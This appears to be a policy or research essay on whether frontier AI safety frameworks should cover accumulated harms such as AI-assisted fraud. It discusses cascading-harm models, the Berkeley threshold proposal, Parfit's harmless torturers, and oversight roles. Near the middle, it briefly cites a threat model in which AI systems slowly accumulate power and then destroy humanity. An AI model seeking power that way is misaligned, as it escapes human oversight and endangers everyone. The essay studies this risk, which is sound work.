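Developers can also test more directly for some catastrophes than for accumulated harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a linear path to a biological attack, in which a model helps someone make a pathogen, the person releases it, and people die. A developer can test whether its model helps with the first step. On a non-linear path, many minor failures interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Chin recommends different methods for such risks, including regulating how parts of a system depend on one another, but an AI developer controls few of those dependencies.

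Widening a framework to cover these harms might also weaken it. Suppose a company has to pause any release that crosses a threshold, and one threshold is for fraud. Any model that writes well could help a scammer, so every release might cross the fraud threshold. Executives would get used to approving exceptions, and might one day treat a warning about biological weapons as routine too. Testing would also suffer if a team of 40 had to cover eight risks instead of four.

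Even *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a University of California, Berkeley proposal for much wider thresholds, accepts part of this reasoning. It suggests that developers might start with the risks that have the fewest feasible defences. For example, they might set a firm limit for biological weapons before setting one for cyberattacks, because a software fix is usually cheaper and faster than a physical defence.

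These are good reasons to treat fraud differently from biological weapons, but they depend on the other institutions coping. Scams cost Americans an estimated $68 billion in 2025, which casts doubt on that. Uncertainty about AI's share of the losses doesn't favour narrow frameworks either, because a company that doesn't know the share can't assume it is small.

### How small harms could lead to a collapse

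Some of the people who want wider frameworks think that small harms could end in a catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this definition leaves out a slower route:

1. Many different AI systems cause separate, local problems, such as fraud, false news and job losses.
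2. Each problem spreads to the parts of society most closely connected to it. Job losses, for example, affect politics as well as the economy.
3. The problems make one another worse.
4. Society gradually loses its ability to recover, so each new problem does more damage than it once would have.
5. A shock that society could previously have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into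 wars. The blackout triggers the collapse, but it does so much damage because of the harms that built up before it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. But connections can also help societies recover, since a vaccine developed in one country can protect people everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence that societies can't recover from them.

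Ordinary fraud mostly doesn't fit this argument, because a country can go on losing money to scammers without any of the later steps happening.

### Do separate harms reinforce each other?

The argument is weakest where it relies on the problems making one another worse, because harms can reinforce each other without leading to a collapse. Some of the problems surely do reinforce each other. For example, criminals who break into a company can use the stolen data to run more convincing scams, and people who have lost money to a cloned voice may stop trusting real callers.

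Suppose each $100 of damage causes another $50 elsewhere, which causes another $25, and so on. The total comes to $200. If each $100 causes another $90, the total is $1,000, which is still limited. If each dollar of damage causes r dollars of further damage, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the original damage, as long as r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, the damage keeps growing until something stops it.

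People's attempts to fix the damage lower r. If r would otherwise be 1.1, and banks, police and journalists together reduce it by 0.3, to 0.8, the total damage is five times the original instead of growing without limit. To support Kasirzadeh's conclusion, a researcher would therefore have to show that r stays at 1 or above despite these corrections.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises a scenario in which feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people notice what a technology is doing to them and organise against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike over AI. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so the same technology may do lasting damage in one and little in another.

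The criticism is fair to the scenario but a little too strong for the paper as a whole. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the slow route includes partial recoveries, and she lists as an open question how to tell when correction is about to fail. She also gives an example of resistance backfiring, in which citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Jedlička doesn't predict a calm future either, and suggests that fear of advanced AI could itself set off serious social conflict.

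Both have some historical support. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who study how humanity might survive powerful AI, know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. Unrest seems to have led only to temporary delays. But they mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under an old law inspired partly by worries about automation.

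Financial crises are the best example of the whole process. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) how banks reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. This seemed safe for a long time because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. No failures prompted stricter rules until reserves had fallen so low that a shock could bring down many banks together.

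In terms of the arithmetic above, r rose for years while losses stayed small. This is a serious problem for "observe and mitigate", because a developer or regulator who waits for small accidents may not see any until it is too late. Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing the resilience of the whole system. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have used *stress tests*, which estimate whether banks could withstand a sudden shock. A government could ask banks, hospitals and phone companies how they would cope if calls with cloned voices increased tenfold in a month.

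The comparison is limited because banks owe one another money, so one bank's failure directly costs the others. Scam victims, newspaper readers and software maintainers are much less closely connected, and nobody has measured how much harm to one group increases harm to the others. Some of the evidence on AI suggests that these harms correct themselves rather than reinforce one another. For example, most of the persuasive effect of a conversation with AI fades within months, and people who expect scams may be harder to deceive.

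Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to model these feedback loops and check the models against historical data and experiments. She sees no inherent reason to think the slow route less plausible than a sudden AI takeover. That may be true, and it is a reason to study the slow route, but it doesn't show how likely a collapse is.

The two routes can also combine. In their reply to Vredenburgh, Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI systems might slowly accumulate power and then destroy humanity all at once. So even a developer that cares only about sudden catastrophes would have reason to watch some slow trends, such as how much control people hand over to AI.

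### What a wider framework might contain

Besides raising the combined effect of several models, Kasirzadeh objected that Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, left out indirect causes because its definition covered only devastation "directly caused" by a model. AI might contribute to a war by starting an arms race, for example, or to the breakdown of public order by gradually weakening trust in democracy. She suggested simulating how models interact and tracing long chains of cause and effect, but warned that such predictions would be enormously complex.

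She recommended that companies revise their frameworks, that additional frameworks cover what those leave out, and that governments write all of this into regulation. Her criticism is therefore compatible with someone other than the developer doing much of the work.

The Berkeley proposal, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, defines intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality, the economy or a society's values. The harm can come from a chain of related events or from several failures at once, and the researchers want thresholds to account for small harms that compound. An earlier draft defined only risks from malicious use, but the researchers widened the scope after experts at workshops stressed the cumulative effects of AI in areas such as employment.

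Several of their thresholds could apply to small harms:

| Risk | Proposed threshold, in brief | Could many small harms cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model makes attacks efficient enough to threaten new kinds of target | Yes, for example if criminals start attacking small firms they used to ignore |
| Fraud | The model copies identities or obtains sensitive information better than existing techniques do | Partly, since it concerns the technique and not the number of victims |
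| Misinformation | The model's output causes immediate severe harm that could get worse as it spreads | Only if the harm is immediate |
| Discrimination | Bias exceeds industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes | Yes, across many separate decisions |
| Job losses | The system can displace so many workers that large groups fall into poverty | Yes |

The cyberattack threshold would suit the break-ins to more than 600 poorly protected firewalls better than a test against hardened targets does. The misinformation threshold works less well. The researchers worry that AI is already eroding trust in the media, but their threshold requires "immediate severe harms", so even a large loss of trust would not meet it if it happened slowly.

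Most of the thresholds also lack numbers. The researchers offer templates in which a government or company would fill in the percentages. For discrimination, they do give numbers, saying that a ratio of outcomes between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. If a model approved loans for 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the ratio would be 0.75, so an auditor would have reason to investigate. The auditor can calculate this ratio because the lender has a record of every decision, but nobody has a similar record of how a town's trust in phone calls changes.

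The proposal partly answers the worry that a wider framework would be weaker, because crossing a threshold doesn't always mean stopping a release. A company might instead have to manage the risk more carefully, or keep the model out of sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis. If fraud required better monitoring and biological weapons required a pause, executives would be less likely to confuse the two.

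### The harmless torturers

A developer might say that its share of the total is too small to matter. Derek Parfit addressed this kind of excuse with a famous case in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, quoted by Sanchez (2014) in *Harrassment, Racism, & “Harmless Torturers”*. A thousand torturers each used to inflict severe pain on one victim. Now each torturer presses a button that slightly increases the pain of all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

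The torturers are clearly still doing wrong, because each now causes a thousandth of each of a thousand people's pain, which adds up to as much pain as one torturer caused before. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* suggests that someone who inflicts tiny harms on a great many people may sometimes be liable to be killed in their defence. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, discusses the same problem in real disasters. The Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak killed some people and made others ill, but they also slightly harmed many more, who allegedly couldn't perceive the harm.

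The excuse is even weaker for a large developer. In the hypothetical example, a model adds $54 million a year to fraud losses and the average victim loses $3,000, so the model accounts for 18,000 extra victims a year, all of whom would notice the loss. Parfit's case is closer to erosive harm, where one more fraudulent call makes no perceptible difference to whether people in a town trust their phones.

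But the case doesn't show that a developer is as guilty as the people who misuse its model. The torturers knowingly press the button to cause pain, whereas a developer provides a model that most people use for honest work and that scammers choose to use for fraud. How much the developer should do depends on whether it could foresee the fraud, how much a safeguard would prevent and how much it would hinder other users. For example, a phone company has some duty to block known scammers, but it doesn't have to shut down its network.

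Another difference is that withdrawing one model might prevent no fraud, if scammers would switch to another. Parfit changed his mind about such cases. As *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) explains, he held in his book that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because of the harm it does together with other acts. But in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that this had been a mistake, and that people never need to appeal to the effects of what they do together.

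The disagreement affects how developers should measure their contribution. On Parfit's later view, a developer should ask what its own decision changes, which is close to asking about marginal risk. It has no duty on these grounds to withdraw a model if doing so would prevent no fraud. On his earlier view, five developers whose models together cause great harm may all be acting wrongly, even if none could reduce the harm alone. On either view, a developer should adopt a cheap safeguard that would prevent a lot of fraud. Neither view settles whether that safeguard belongs in a frontier safety framework or in an ordinary misuse policy.

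### Dividing the work

No developer can see the full extent of a harm that involves several companies. Suppose three AI companies find 2,000, 1,500 and 1,000 fraudsters among their users. If 600 of them used two companies' models, the total is 3,900 rather than 4,500, but no company could work that out alone. A public body with access to all three lists could, and it could then ask banks how much the victims lost.

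Such a body could also choose a wider scope for its decisions. Vredenburgh discusses the *precautionary principle*, roughly the rule that one shouldn't choose a policy with a large enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose a government tolerates a 2% chance of such harm, and each of 20 releases independently adds a 0.5% chance. No single release is risky enough to stop, but together they create a chance of about 9.5%. The principle recommends going ahead with each release but being cautious about the 20 as a group. It doesn't specify whether to judge the releases separately or together, so it can't settle which recommendation to follow.

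Developers tend to judge one release at a time, so someone else has to look at the whole series. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that would each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She would add central oversight of the most advanced AI. The Berkeley researchers would have academics and civil society assess how severe society-wide risks are, governments decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers keep their models within those limits. They cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

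Combining these ideas with what each organisation can observe gives a plausible division of the work:

| Who | What they can observe | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | What their models can do, and misuse on their own services | Report misuse in a common format and fix weaknesses in their models |
| Banks, phone companies and online platforms | Payments, calls, advertisements and fake accounts | Block scams, report losses and warn customers |
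| Governments | Complaints, surveys and reports from all the companies | Estimate the total, set limits and run stress tests |

This arrangement makes better use of each organisation's knowledge than asking every developer to estimate the total harm. It would also reduce harm unrelated to AI, since a bank that delays suspicious payments protects its customers from scammers whether or not they use AI.

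The danger is that nobody measures these harms or acts on them. Developers have little reason to hand over embarrassing figures unless a law requires it, and an agency with no power over AI companies could publish an alarming total that changes nothing. A narrow framework could still commit a developer to respond to the public estimate without having to calculate it. For example, a developer might promise to strengthen its safeguards within 30 days if the government found that its model was adding more than $100 million a year to fraud losses.

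### What the disagreement turns on

Whether frontier safety frameworks should cover these harms depends largely on whether people can reverse them. Stolen money is sometimes recoverable. Harms that appear slowly but can only be prevented early are harder cases. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a decline might take a long time, but that near-term choices could determine whether it happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could lose influence over society through small steps, cites his warning. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI to become harder to remove as more of the economy depends on it. The most useful evidence would be studies of whether trust and skills return after a source of harm disappears, which short experiments can't show.

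People also disagree about who can observe the total harm. Developers know far more than outsiders about misuse of their own services, but much less about the resulting losses. The argument for making developers responsible for tracking the total would be stronger if their counts closely matched the cases that banks and police confirm. Most published figures currently count enforcement actions rather than harm.

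AI's share of the harm affects which remedy is worth the effort. If AI accounted for 5% of the $68 billion that Americans lose to scams each year, perfect safeguards on every model could save at most $3.4 billion, and better protection at banks would probably save more. At 30%, the safeguards could save up to $20.4 billion. Experiments that compare scammers with and without AI could help estimate this share.

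There is least evidence on whether widening a framework weakens its work on catastrophic risks. People on both sides worry that their concerns will lose attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) mentions Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the preoccupation with existential risk, who questioned in 2023 how seriously people should take worries about it. Li and colleagues, by contrast, want attention to accumulated harm alongside existential threats. Meta has covered fraud since its first framework and still tests its models for hacking, so one company can do both, but this doesn't show whether its hacking tests would have been better if its staff had worked on nothing else. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many people and hours a company devoted to each risk before and after it widened its framework, and whether its tests for catastrophic risks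 became less thorough.
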